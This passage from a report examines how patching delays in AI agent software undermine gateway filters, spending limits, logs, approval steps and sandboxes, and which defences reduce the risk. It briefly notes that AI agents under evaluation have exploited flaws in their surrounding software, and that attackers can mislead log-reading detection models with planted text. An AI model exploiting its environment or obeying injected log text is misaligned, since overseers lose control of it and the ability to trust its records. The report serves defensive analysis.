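Package indexes also offer ways to check where a release came from. With trusted publishing, a project tells PyPI which automated workflow may publish its package, and PyPI gives that workflow a short-lived token for each release. The project therefore doesn't need to store a permanent key that someone could steal. Signed provenance is a digitally signed record of how and where a file was built. Users can check it to see whether the file came through the project's normal release process.

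FutureSearch argues that trusted publishing would have prevented the March attack. LiteLLM would not have needed the PyPI key that was stolen, and users who checked for provenance could have noticed that it was missing. But the compromised scanner was running inside LiteLLM's pipeline. If the new publishing workflow had shared an environment with the scanner, the attackers might have found a way to use the workflow's temporary token. LiteLLM later addressed this problem by separating its scans from publishing.

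An attacker can still use a compromised developer account to publish a malicious package under trusted publishing, although *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), a post from Mozilla.ai, claims this is impossible. LiteLLM had adopted trusted publishing before the October attack, but the attacker used stolen GitHub accounts to change, start and approve the official release process. LiteLLM says its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malicious version, so that version carried a genuine signature.

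Attackers did much the same to TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. According to Agarwal, the malicious packages carried valid provenance, so organisations that checked it saw nothing wrong. Provenance can show which process built a file, but someone still has to judge whether the code is safe and whether the people who approved it were really the project's developers.

A more detailed check might have helped in October, because the release system had taken its code from the wrong repository. If the provenance record named that repository, users could have spotted the change by comparing it with the usual one, though not by checking only that LiteLLM had signed the release.

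## Which safeguards depend on this software, and what do patching delays do to them?

Most safeguards that operators add to an AI agent run inside the gateway or the framework, so an attacker who takes over that software may gain control of the safeguards too. Until the operator patches the software, the safeguards usually keep working, but the operator can't be sure nobody has tampered with them. The main exceptions are safeguards that someone else controls, such as a hosted model's training and the provider's filters.

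A safeguard can also fail by accident, for example when a database stops responding. It fails open if the agent's work continues without it, and it fails closed if the work stops. Product documentation usually explains which will happen. Fail-open and fail-closed settings offer little protection against an attacker who has taken over the program that applies them.

### Filters and spending limits in the gateway

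LiteLLM's gateway can check a request before or while the model processes it, or check the answer before the user receives it, according to LiteLLM's *Guardrails*. Another mode only records what the filter found, without blocking anything.

Many of these filters come from outside companies. Cygnal, made by the AI security company Gray Swan, scores each conversation from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to break the operator's policy. The gateway sends the conversation to Cygnal, reads the score and blocks the request if the score is too high, according to LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*. Even if Gray Swan keeps its servers fully patched, the filter still depends on the operator to patch the gateway.

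Suppliers set different defaults for what happens when a check fails. The table draws on the Cygnal page, LiteLLM's *Vigil Guard*, LiteLLM's page about a filter called PromptGuard, and the documentation of two other suppliers, Fiddler and Mend.

| Filter | What goes wrong | What happens by default |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | Cygnal returns an error, no answer or an unusable score | the request continues and the gateway logs the failure |
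| Vigil Guard | the gateway can't reach the filter | the gateway blocks the request |
| PromptGuard | the gateway can't reach the filter | the gateway blocks the request |
| Fiddler | the gateway can't reach the filter | the gateway blocks the request |
| Fiddler | one of Fiddler's own checks doesn't finish | the request continues |
| Mend | a check fails to run | the request continues |

Operators can change all these defaults, but a setting only works if the installed version supports it. Fiddler warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept the "fail_on_error" setting but silently ignore it. An operator who was behind on updates could have chosen the strict behaviour without knowing that it wasn't in effect.

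Suppliers have a practical reason to let requests through, since every application that uses a gateway stops when the gateway does. Jaffer (2026), in *Making the AI Gateway Resilient to Redis Failures*, argues that a production gateway has to stay up even during failures of Redis, the fast data store it uses for rate limits and spending records.

Spending limits matter for agents because an agent stuck in a loop or a thief with a stolen virtual key can run up a large bill. The gateway enforces a limit by comparing it with the spending recorded in its database. Without a database, the gateway logs one warning when it starts and then keeps serving requests past the overall limit, according to LiteLLM's *Budgets, Rate Limits*. Limits for individual keys, teams and users also require a database.

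Operators who run several copies of the gateway also need Redis, because otherwise each copy applies the limits separately, according to LiteLLM's *Production rollout*. Without Redis, ten copies with a limit of 100 requests a minute could together let through 1,000.

Operators can store filter settings in the same database, and each copy of the gateway reloads them every 30 seconds by default, according to LiteLLM's *Production Best Practices*. SC Media reported that the login flaw of April 2026 could let an attacker change that database. Until operators with exposed gateways installed the fix, they could not be sure that the spending limits and any filters stored there were still the ones they had chosen.

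### Logs of what the agent did

A log lets people find out afterwards what an agent did, but it doesn't stop the agent from doing harm. Either the gateway or a library inside the agent's program writes the log.

Langfuse's logging library sends its records in the background so that the agent doesn't have to wait, and it catches its own errors so that a logging problem can't crash the application. This kind of logging fails open, meaning that if it breaks, the agent carries on and some of its actions may go unrecorded. LangChain documents a setting that makes a program wait until it has sent its records, which reduces the risk of losing some when the program ends early. With either approach, the records are reliable only if the program that writes them is.

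Records stored on a separate system before a break-in stay useful unless the attacker also obtained the right to change them. Records written after the break-in can't establish what the agent did. The operator often doesn't know when the break-in happened, so they can't tell where the reliable part of the log ends. If a flaw was open for 43 days and the operator can't rule out a break-in, all 43 days of records are in doubt.

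A late patch can also lead directly to lost records. As a stopgap in April, LiteLLM's maintainers offered a setting that stops the gateway from writing errors to its database. LiteLLM also recommends this setting for production systems, to keep the database small, but advises operators to send the errors to a separate logging system. An operator who applied the stopgap without such a system would have lost the error records.

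### Tool permissions and human approval

The framework receives each tool request from the model and carries it out, so it is a natural place to check what an agent may do. Claude Code, for example, checks its permission rules before any tool runs, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The rules cover shell commands, file reads and edits, web fetches, and calls to outside services through MCP.

The program that checks these rules also runs the tools. An attacker who takes control of it can do whatever the operating system and network allow it to do, which may be far more than the rules allow.

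Many frameworks can pause an agent before a risky action until a person approves. The framework saves the agent's state and continues when an answer arrives, so approval should fail closed, meaning that the action does not happen if nobody answers. But Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used open-source frameworks and found that none fully provided the protection implied by its approval, cancellation and timeout controls.

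Approval also depends on the framework to describe the action accurately and to limit the agent to that action. A person who clicks "approve" has agreed to the description on the screen. If an attacker controls the framework, a record of the approval no longer proves that anyone agreed to what happened.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. The operating system enforces these limits, so a sandbox usually depends less on the agent software than a filter or a permission check does.

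In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, the operating system restricts the shell commands the agent runs and every process those commands start, according to Anthropic. A faulty program running inside the sandbox is still restricted. But Claude Code starts the sandbox and sets its rules, so the safeguard still depends partly on Claude Code and its settings.

Claude Code's sandbox is off unless a user or administrator turns it on. If it can't start, for instance because a required package is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it by default. An administrator can make Claude Code exit instead.

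The sandbox also covers only shell commands. Claude Code's file tools, local MCP connectors and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) work outside it, so it does not protect against a flaw in a connector. Operators can run the whole Claude Code process inside a container or a virtual machine, which puts the connectors under the same limits. Anthropic cautions that some risk remains even then, because an agent with network access can still leak any data it can read.

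A flaw in an agent framework does not by itself remove a boundary that the operating system enforces from outside the framework. But operating systems have security flaws too, and their operators also have to patch them.

### Stored credentials

A gateway holds the real provider keys and gives applications virtual ones, so an operator can cut off one application without affecting the rest. This safeguard works only while the real keys stay secret.

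LiteLLM can encrypt the provider keys in its database with a separate secret called a salt key, which the operator supplies in an environment variable. Someone who obtains only a copy of the database should then be unable to read the provider keys, which is some reassurance about the April flaw. But the gateway has to decrypt a key to use it, so encryption can't protect the keys from an attacker who controls the gateway's machine.

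In an ordinary failure, the credential store mostly fails closed. For example, if an operator changes the salt key, the gateway can no longer read the stored provider keys. During a database outage, the gateway keeps accepting recently checked virtual keys for 60 seconds by default, but can't look up others.

Operators can choose to let requests through during an outage. The gateway then treats callers it can't identify as ordinary users with restricted rights. LiteLLM warns operators to do this only on a private network that the public internet can't reach.

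A stolen provider key also keeps working after the flaw is patched, so the exposure window for credentials lasts until the operator replaces them, which may be much later. Until then, an attacker can use the key directly with the provider, where the gateway's filters, spending limits and logs don't apply. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told SC Media that such software should "be assessed like a secrets manager or certificate authority", the systems that organisations usually protect most carefully.

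### Safeguards that someone else runs

A hosted model refuses some requests because of how its developer trained it. An attacker who takes over a customer's gateway can't retrain that model or change filters that the provider runs on its own servers. Both safeguards still apply to requests made with a stolen provider key.

However, the provider sees only the model's input and output text. It can't check which command the framework actually ran, and it usually doesn't know the customer's own rules, such as which agent may read the payroll. The model also relies on the framework to pass along its task and its tools' results accurately, so even a well-trained model may do harm if someone else controls what the framework passes to it.

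Self-hosting a model removes much of this separation. The operator's own model server loads the model and passes on its answers, so an operator who patches that server late can't be sure the answers are the model's.

The provider of a hosted service does the patching. A company that runs a workflow tool for thousands of customers can update the software for all of them in a day, and none of them has to notice an advisory, test a release or replace a container. But customers usually can't see which version is running, so they have to trust the provider to patch promptly. A single late patch or break-in at the provider can also affect every customer.

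### How often is a known flaw open?

A simple model shows how the number of flaws and the patching delay combine. Suppose that serious flaws in a component become public at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and that the operator leaves each one unpatched for *L* years. A known flaw is open today if it became public within the past *L* years. On average, *rL* flaws become public in a period of that length, and if they arrive at random, the chance of none at all is exp(-*rL*). The chance that at least one known flaw is open is therefore:

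1 - exp(-*rL*)

With six serious flaws a year and a delay of 43 days, Verizon's median, *rL* is 6 × 43/365, or about 0.71, and the chance is 51 per cent. The table gives the chance for other delays, and for an operator who runs three independent components with six flaws a year each.

| Time each flaw stays unpatched | One component | At least one of three components |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 5% | 14% |
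| 14 days | 21% | 50% |
| 43 days | 51% | 88% |

These inputs are illustrative. Six a year is a round number, and the true rate varies widely between projects. PraisonAI, for example, had 120 advisories in half a year. The 43-day figure is for software in general and excludes the time before a scanner detects a flaw.

They are also a median, but when delays vary, *L* should be the mean, which is often much longer. Lbath and colleagues cite research in which a patch for software on staff computers took more than six months to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's machines. With six flaws a year, the chance of an open flaw would be 64 per cent using Qualys' median of 63 days for Jenkins, and 91 per cent using its mean of 146 days.

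Flaws that arrive in batches have the opposite effect. If the six flaws came in two batches of three, and a single update fixed each batch, the chance at 43 days would fall from 51 to 21 per cent. Some of PraisonAI's advisories arrived in batches.

The model also includes only known flaws, so it would have left out the MONAI Label flaw during the weeks when attackers could use it but nobody had disclosed it.

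### Open does not mean attacked

At six flaws a year and VulnCheck's general ratio of 1.4 per cent, a flaw with a known attack would appear about once every twelve years, and that attack might be on another organisation.

For some products that average is far too low. Langflow has had six flaws with known attacks, or roughly 4.5 a year. If flaws like these stay open for 43 days each, the chance that at least one is open at a given moment is 41 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent at the general ratio. Langflow is an extreme case because attackers have used so many of its flaws. Most agent software probably falls between the two figures.

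The rate is probably higher for flaws that need no login, on servers that anyone can reach, because an attacker can write one program and try it on every such server without first stealing a password or tricking an employee. The general ratio also includes flaws that are much harder to use at scale, such as those that require an account or access to the internal network. CISA's patching deadlines reflect the same view of the risk.

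However, this argument is based on how attacks work, not on a measured rate. The flaws in Marimo, Langflow and LiteLLM that attackers reached so quickly needed no login, but security companies may watch such flaws more closely than others. The n8n flaw disclosed in January 2026 also needed no login, but there was no evidence of attacks in the first days.

The attacker may also be an AI agent already running on the software. Agents under evaluation have exploited flaws in the software around them, and Lbath and colleagues describe one such incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

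### Why safeguards on one host are not separate layers

Companies that deploy powerful AI systems sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. These arguments often rely on several layers of protection, on the reasoning that if one misses something, another will catch it.

Layering safeguards can greatly reduce the chance that all of them fail if the layers fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example with ten independent safety techniques, each with a one-in-ten chance of failing. The chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) multiplies failure probabilities in the same way and adds that correlated failures, where one cause defeats several layers, reduce the benefit.

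Safeguards that share a host can all fail at once. Suppose a gateway runs four safeguards, and each misses a harmful action one time in ten. If they fail independently, all four miss it one time in 10,000. But suppose there is also a 1 per cent chance that an attacker controls the gateway and can switch off all four. The total chance of failure rises to about 1 per cent, a hundred times higher. A fifth safeguard on the same gateway would hardly change that figure, because nearly all the risk comes from an attacker controlling the gateway.

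The exposure model gives a similar contrast. Suppose three components each have six flaws a year and a 43-day patch delay. If an attacker can defeat the safeguards through any one of the three, what matters is the chance that at least one has an open flaw, which is 88 per cent. If the safeguards are independent and the attacker has to get past all three, what matters is the chance that all three have an open flaw at once, which is 13 per cent. That second chance would be higher if one overworked team maintained all three components and fell behind on them all at the same time.

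A safety case might list a filter, a spending limit, a log and a set of tool permissions as four layers, even though all four run on one LiteLLM gateway and keep their data in one database. Listing the safeguards by host and database instead of by function would make the shared weakness visible.

Recent work on the safety of agents already points in this direction, though mostly in general terms:

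- Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose an assurance structure that covers the software around a model as well as the model itself, with independent verification and monitoring while the system runs.
- *Looking Forward* (2025) sorts the possible failures of an agent system into eleven layers, from hardware up to the agent, and warns that a fault in one can spread to others. It concludes that nobody can ensure reliability by looking at each layer in isolation.
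- *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the most concrete rule, for robots and other physical agents. Emergency stops should keep working even if the model, the network or the software that coordinates the agent fails.

The rule for physical agents also applies well to software. For each safeguard, the writer of a safety case can ask whether it would still work if an attacker controlled the framework or gateway. An account-wide limit set by the provider or a firewall on another machine would still work, but a spending limit inside the gateway would not.

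### What a test of a safeguard covers

Safety cases also rely on test results, such as the share of harmful requests that a filter blocked. These results apply to the versions the testers used. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) documents 18 cases in which a safeguard was running but the information it needed, or the result it produced, never reached the point where the decision was made. The cases come from 11 groups of projects, including four from LiteLLM.

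One flaw was in NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for building filters. A filter correctly recognised forbidden text and reported a match, but the toolkit did not pass the match to the step that blocks the output, so the text went through. A test of the filter alone would have missed this flaw.

Liao tested each case by giving the same harmless marker to the version just before a public repair and to the repaired version, in the exact place that the repair had changed. Liao confirmed a case only if the older version missed the marker and the repaired one caught it. In 14 of the 18 cases, the fault affected an actual decision, such as whether to block a text or pause a tool. In three of those 14, the agent kept working past a point where the operator had configured a stop. In five of the cases, Liao also ran ordinary tests of whether the software worked, and the faulty version passed them all.

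The faults were ordinary mistakes in how parts of the software fitted together, and no attacker was involved. Until an operator installed the repair, the safeguard looked active but didn't work. Liao chose cases that were practical to reproduce, so the 18 cases don't show how common such faults are. A check of 55 randomly chosen code changes found no such faults.

Intentional changes to the software can also make a test result out of date. LiteLLM 1.94.0 began to apply a person's own spending limit to keys that belong to a team, and 1.95.0 stopped doing so. A correct test result for that limit on 1.94.0 would therefore have been wrong for 1.95.0.

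Staying on the version that passed the tests doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers keep finding flaws in it. At six serious flaws a year, there is an even chance that at least one will become public within about six weeks of the test, and a 95 per cent chance within six months. The operator then has to either update and repeat at least some of the tests, or keep relying on software with known flaws. If a safety case included a version number and a maximum patching delay, readers could at least tell when its evidence had expired.

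### Have late patches disabled safeguards in practice?

The argument so far is mostly about what could happen. The published accounts of the attacks on LiteLLM, Langflow, Marimo and PraisonAI don't describe anyone switching off a filter, raising a spending limit or forging an approval. Liao's cases come closest to measured examples, because a missing update did leave a safeguard ineffective. But they are laboratory reproductions, so they don't show how many operators were affected or whether anyone was harmed.

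The lack of reports of attackers tampering with these safeguards is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. Many of the detailed accounts of attacks come from honeypots, which have no real agents to restrain or approvals to forge. Investigators of real break-ins tend to look for stolen data first, and if the attacker altered the logs, there may be little evidence left to find.

Attackers may also have had no reason to interfere with these safeguards. Most of those in the published accounts wanted keys or computing power, and a stolen provider key works without the gateway. Someone who wanted to misuse the agent itself, for instance by using its access to a company's email or payments, would have a much stronger motive to interfere with permissions, approvals and logs.

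## What reduces the risk when a patch comes too late?

Attackers have reached agent software within hours of a public notice and, in the MONAI Label case, about ten weeks before one, so some protection has to be in place before anyone reports a flaw. Operators can make the software hard for strangers to reach and keep little worth stealing on the machine that runs it. Once a flaw is public, they can block the faulty function and watch for intruders until they install the fix.

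Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 measures proposed in response to AI systems that find vulnerabilities. They rate the evidence as strong if the measure improved security in real use, either later data or a second organisation confirmed the result, and the seller wasn't the only source. They rate any other measured result on real software as moderate, unless it comes only from the seller. They rate everything else as weak, including common advice that nobody has measured.

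| Measure | Evidence | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | strong | memory errors fell from 76% of Android's platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | moderate | tailoring an operating system's core to its task removed 50 to 85% of its attack surface |
| Splitting software into isolated parts | moderate | reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from nine to two in six months |
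| Automatic updates | moderate | reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, against 41 days for manual updates |
| Automated updates of libraries | moderate | projects accepted 65% of security updates, and 3% broke the build |
| Giving each account the fewest possible permissions | weak | no measured result |
| Detecting intruders with language models | weak | one vendor reports that 80% of its alerts were correct |

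Memory-safe languages, the measure with the strongest evidence, would do little for most agent software. They stop a program from reading or overwriting memory it shouldn't touch. Agent frameworks and gateways are mostly written in Python, which already does this, and the most common flaws in them, such as code injection and missing logins, can occur in any language. Memory-safe languages would mainly help with the parts of model servers written in C or C++. The Android figure is also a share, so it doesn't show how far the number of memory errors fell.

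A weak grade means that nobody has tested the measure well. It isn't evidence that the measure fails. Lbath and colleagues also found no test of any of the 15 measures against attackers who use language models, so even the strong grade is based on performance against older kinds of attack.

### Keeping strangers away from the service

A firewall or private network can limit connections to machines the operator knows. An outsider then can't send the request that triggers a flaw, even if the fix is released or installed late. This also protects against undisclosed flaws, which no patching policy can do. Such a limit would probably have kept the attacker's agents from reaching the MONAI Label servers directly.

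Keeping the software on a private network is less convenient. Remote staff need a secure connection to that network, and some features are useful only if the public can reach them, such as a chatbot built with Langflow or an n8n form that customers fill in. An operator can make only those features public and keep the administration pages private, but must still patch the public part as quickly as before.

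A private network also doesn't stop every attack. A malicious web page could send commands to Ray through a browser that was already behind the firewall, and the operators' own installers downloaded the hijacked LiteLLM releases. An agent on a private network may still read emails and documents from strangers.

Removing unneeded functions also helps, because attackers can't use code that isn't there. Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic used Claude on OpenSSH, a widely used remote-access program, to remove a fifth of the code that a caller can reach before logging in. Agent software usually comes with many optional connectors, so operators who disable the unused ones have fewer advisories to worry about.

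Requiring a login protects a server that strangers can reach, unless the flaw is in the login check itself. It helps most when it is on by default, because many operators never change the settings. Wiz found, for example, that nearly one in ten public LiteLLM gateways accepted a default master key or no key at all.

### PraisonAI's new defaults

PraisonAI changed its defaults after the flaw that a scanner probed within four hours in May 2026. Before version 4.6.34, the server generated by its deployment command accepted connections from other machines and required no login. According to PraisonAI's documentation, the server now accepts connections only from its own machine and requires a token with each request. If the operator doesn't supply a token, the server creates and displays a random one when it starts. Operators therefore get these protections without configuring anything or reading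 the advisory.

The change breaks programs that used the server without a token. An operator who lets the server choose the token also has to pass on a new one after every restart. For people upgrading, the documentation lists a "quick fix" that turns the login off and opens the server to other machines again. The documentation includes a warning that this removes the protection, but an operator whose programs have just stopped working may use it anyway and never restore the protection.

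New defaults may also fail to protect existing installations. Clark found that the project's sample deployment file explicitly turned the login off and opened the server to the network, without a warning. A default normally applies only where the operator's own file leaves a setting out, so operators who copied the sample may still be running an open server even after upgrading.

Version 4.6.34 may not have fixed the default everywhere. Debian's *CVE-2026-47393* describes a later flaw that left the login off in servers generated by versions before 4.6.40. This conflicts with the project's own account. The US record, NVD's *CVE-2026-47393 Detail*, says that people who followed the quick-start guide got a server open to other machines.

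A separate PraisonAI server, which offers tools over the Model Context Protocol, had no login by default until version 4.6.78, according to Rapid7. By default it accepted connections only from its own machine, so outsiders could reach it only if the operator had changed that setting. This restriction limited the harm from the missing login, but the developers still had to find and fix the missing login in each component.

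### Leaving less to steal

CISA and its partners advise organisations not to give AI agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In practice, an agent that only reads a calendar should have a credential that can't change the calendar or open the mailbox. An attacker who takes over the agent's machine then gets only what that credential allows.

Credentials that expire also limit the harm from a theft. An attacker who copies a token valid for an hour can use it for an hour at most, whereas a permanent key works until someone cancels it. Expiry doesn't shorten the patching delay, and it helps little against an intruder who stays on the machine and can request new tokens as the agent would.

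Narrow, short-lived credentials take work to set up, and not every service offers them. The system that issues them has to be running whenever the agent is, and it needs patching too. It is much easier to give an agent one powerful key, as LiteLLM's team did with the GitHub token that an attacker stole in October. Least privilege has a weak grade because studies are lacking. Since the mechanism is simple, the main open questions are how many break-ins it would make harmless in practice and whether organisations keep permissions narrow over time.

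### Moving filters and logs to another machine

If a gateway holds the provider's key, the filter and the log, one flaw can expose all three. An operator can instead put the filter and the key on a second machine, which checks each request and forwards it to the provider. A firewall then has to stop the agent's machine from contacting the provider directly. An attacker who controls the agent can still send harmful requests through the second machine, but can't switch off the filter or take the key.

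This only works if no copy of the key remains in the agent's settings, because a thief could use it to bypass the filter from anywhere. The two machines also shouldn't run the same gateway software, because an attacker may be able to use the same flaw on both.

CISA recommends collecting logs on a separate platform that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. The agent's machine should have permission to add logs but not to change or delete them, so that logs from before a break-in stay reliable.

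The second machine adds a small delay to each request and is another system to patch. It also holds copies of prompts and answers, which may be private. A late patch on the agent's machine no longer puts every safeguard in doubt, although patching still takes as long as before.

The best-measured example of this kind of separation is Site Isolation in the Chrome browser, which runs pages from different websites in separate processes so that a flaw in one page is less likely to expose data from another. Lbath and colleagues report that Site Isolation covers 94 bugs of this type from 2014 to 2018. Reports fell from nine to two, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small. Agent operators also have to build the separation from several suppliers' software, whereas Chrome's developers built it into a single product.

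Using different software on each machine may help less if language models wrote all of it, because the models tend to make similar mistakes. In a benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, three versions of a program written by language models gave only 43 per cent of the benefit that independent versions would have given.

### Blocking the faulty function

When an advisory appears, an operator can often block the faulty function well before installing a fix. Some products have a setting for this, like the one LiteLLM's maintainers offered in April. Otherwise, a web application firewall, which inspects requests before they reach the server, can refuse those that use the function. Blocking the function takes minutes once the operator knows which one is at fault, and it reduces the risk both while waiting for a release and while testing it. Langflow's users, who waited four weeks for a working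 stable release, had the most to gain from this.

For PraisonAI, Clark suggested firewall or log rules for requests sent to the two unprotected pages without login details. A rule that blocks these requests would also have to check that any login details are valid, because the server accepted everyone.

Like a patch, a block can cover the reported route and miss another. Bishop Fox suspected that LiteLLM's stopgap had this flaw, and operators rarely have a good way to test for it. Blocking may also disable something people need, such as public forms in n8n. If no narrow block is possible, the remaining choice is to take the service offline, which CISA tells organisations to consider when they can't patch soon.

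### Detecting an intruder

Run-time detection looks for signs that an attacker is already in the system, such as a web server starting an unfamiliar program or connecting to an unknown address. It doesn't depend on knowing which flaw they used, so it can work against a zero-day.

Run-time detection often misses the first step of an attack. In the PraisonAI case, according to Clark, existing detection rules would catch suspicious programs and connections started by the agent's tools, but not the request that exploited the missing login. An attacker who only ran the operator's workflow repeatedly, to waste money on model calls, might trigger no alert. Clark still calls run-time detection the most effective defence against rapid exploitation, but Lbath and colleagues' grades don't establish that.

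Agents are harder to monitor than most servers because they routinely start programs and contact outside services. Monitoring rules strict enough to catch attacks therefore produce many false alarms. A machine that runs one narrow workflow is easier to monitor than one where an agent may write and run any code.

Language models could help by sorting the alerts, but the early results are mixed. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor whose system was right in 80 per cent of its alerts over 120 days. In another study, models missed at least 40.4 per cent of the alerts from real attacks in one scenario. A third showed that attackers could mislead a model by getting text into the logs it reads, so a detector that reads the records of a compromised agent faces much the same risk as an agent that reads emails from strangers.

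Detection may also come too late to protect the secrets. The attacker on Sysdig's LMDeploy honeypot made ten requests in eight minutes, and few security teams investigate an alert that fast. A late alert still shows which keys to replace and how much of the log to distrust. To stop the theft, the system would have to cut the connection automatically, so each false alarm would interrupt the agent's work.

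### Updating automatically

Automatic updates shorten the time to deploy because a fix doesn't have to wait for someone to notice it. The 27-day and 41-day figures in the table cover 8.4 million vulnerable machines, but the research dates from 2015 or earlier and did not study agent software.

The improvement is useful but modest. If a component has six serious flaws a year and the two medians are treated as average delays, the chance that at least one known flaw is open at any given moment would fall from 49 per cent with manual updates to 36 per cent with automatic ones. Even the automatic median of 27 days is far too slow against an attacker who arrives on the first day. A server that checks for updates every night would do much better, if a working release exists.

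Automated tools can also propose updates to the libraries inside a program. In one study, only 3 per cent of security updates broke the build, yet most projects in another study kept outdated libraries. Lbath and colleagues advise operators to accept the proposed updates automatically once they pass tests, and to measure how long they take to deploy updates. For agent software, those tests should cover the safeguards, because a release that changes how a spending limit works can install without any error.

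Automatic updates also fetch malicious releases sooner, which is the reason for cooldowns.

### Replacing stolen keys

Stolen keys still work after the machine is patched, so the operator also has to replace them. The first step is to patch or disconnect the machine, because an attacker can steal the new keys too if it is still vulnerable. The next step is to cancel the old keys with the services that issued them, not just delete them from the settings. LiteLLM's team skipped this step before the October break-in.

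Clark advised PraisonAI's users to replace every credential in their workflow file and check their model providers' bills from 11 May, when the advisory entered GitHub's database. But the flaw had been in the software since version 2.5.6, so operators had reason to check earlier bills too.

Replacing a shared key can stop every application that uses it, so operators put it off when they aren't sure anything was stolen. If each application has its own key, replacing one interrupts only that application. Practice also makes replacement easier, and CISA recommends rehearsing the response to stolen credentials in particular. It also recommends practising how to save disk images and the contents of memory, since a rushed clean-up can destroy the evidence of what the attacker took.

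### CISA's alert on AI-driven attack tools

Much of this advice appears in an alert that CISA dated 30 November 2026 and sent to subscribers the next day. The alert covers "agentic offensive frameworks", in which language models carry out stages of an attack. CISA names five, including ARTEX and Cairn, the tool that found the MONAI Label flaw.

According to CISA, these tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try more varied routes into each one, but don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. If that is right, defenders still need the measures they already know, but they can rely less on being too obscure to attack.

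The MONAI Label case fits the claim about techniques, because path traversal is an old kind of mistake, but it fits the claim about vulnerabilities less well, because the flaw was new and in software that few attackers would have studied by hand. Limiting what the internet can reach, which is CISA's first recommendation, protects against such a flaw better than faster patching does.

The alert also recommends phishing-resistant logins and dividing networks into sections, so that a break-in on one machine doesn't give access to the rest. CISA suggests watching for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. Bursts are a reasonable sign of today's attack tools, though an attacker could easily slow the activity down. Organisations should also decide in advance who may disconnect a system, which saves time when an attack takes minutes.

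CISA gives no figures on how well these measures work, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies such attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

### Paying for fixes

Operators can do little about the time to fix, which depends largely on how much work maintainers can handle. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI*, a guide from two open-source foundations (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to evaluate a vulnerability report. At that rate, evaluating the reports behind PraisonAI's 120 advisories in half a year would have taken one person 120 to 960 hours, or three weeks to five and a half months of full-time work. That excludes the time spent writing fixes and reading any duplicate or mistaken reports.

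Lbath and colleagues recommend that funders spend more on review, patches and backports than on further findings. A backport is a fix adapted to an older version, so operators can install it without taking every other change made since. LiteLLM's April fix arrived among more than seventy changes, and a backport could have shortened the time to deploy it.

Lbath and colleagues base their recommendation on the low share of bulk reports that maintainers fix. In the programme Patch the Planet, maintainers had fixed only 24 per cent of the reported flaws, but they merged 69 per cent of the patches it offered. Supplying a patch seems to help, although the programme may have written patches for the easier flaws. Lbath and colleagues present the recommendation as their own deduction, and it hasn't been tested against existing records.

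Aniszczyk and colleagues reach the same view from the maintainers' side. They ask researchers to send a proposed patch and test cases with each report, and they want maintainers to have the AI tools that researchers use to find flaws. Their foundations represent open-source projects and would benefit from this support, but they concede that its main limit is how slowly organisations update, even when fixes are ready.

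The law can also put pressure on suppliers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets tight deadlines for manufacturers to report and repair vulnerabilities and allows steep fines, according to Aniszczyk and colleagues. But many manufacturers build open-source components into their products, and the volunteers who maintain those components may be unable or unwilling to keep up with the deadlines.

Aniszczyk and colleagues expect some manufacturers to respond by copying a project and repairing their own copy. This could get a fix to a manufacturer's customers sooner, but users may struggle to tell which copy contains which fixes, and every copy needs someone to maintain it. Aniszczyk and colleagues suggest that manufacturers first consider helping the original project, where one repair reaches everyone.

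### How much should an advisory reveal?

Attackers needed little beyond the advisory to exploit flaws such as the one in Marimo. One response is to publish only the affected versions, the severity and the fixed version at first, and the technical explanation weeks later. Operators who can install the fix at once need nothing more, and attackers would have to work out the technical details themselves.

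Attackers may no longer need long to turn a public patch into an exploit, now that AI models can do it within hours. A flaw may also become known before there is a patch. According to Lbath and colleagues, in October 2026 three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and attackers tried to use it before the agreed publication date. Linux's maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

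Vague advisories would also hurt operators who can't patch immediately, because they need to know which function to block. Clark's detection advice for PraisonAI depends on the names of the unprotected pages, which the advisory supplied. Without such details, those operators could only take the service offline or wait.

Aniszczyk and colleagues want researchers to give working exploit code to maintainers privately, because it speeds up the repair, and to keep it from the public until a fix is available. They accept that the code is as useful to attackers as to defenders. Withholding it from the public seems sensible, since an operator can block a vulnerable function without the exploit code.

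Keeping the exploit code secret for much longer would also have a downside. JFrog used a public demonstration of the attack to confirm that Langflow 1.8.2 was still vulnerable. Operators would have had no easy way to learn this from the version number alone.
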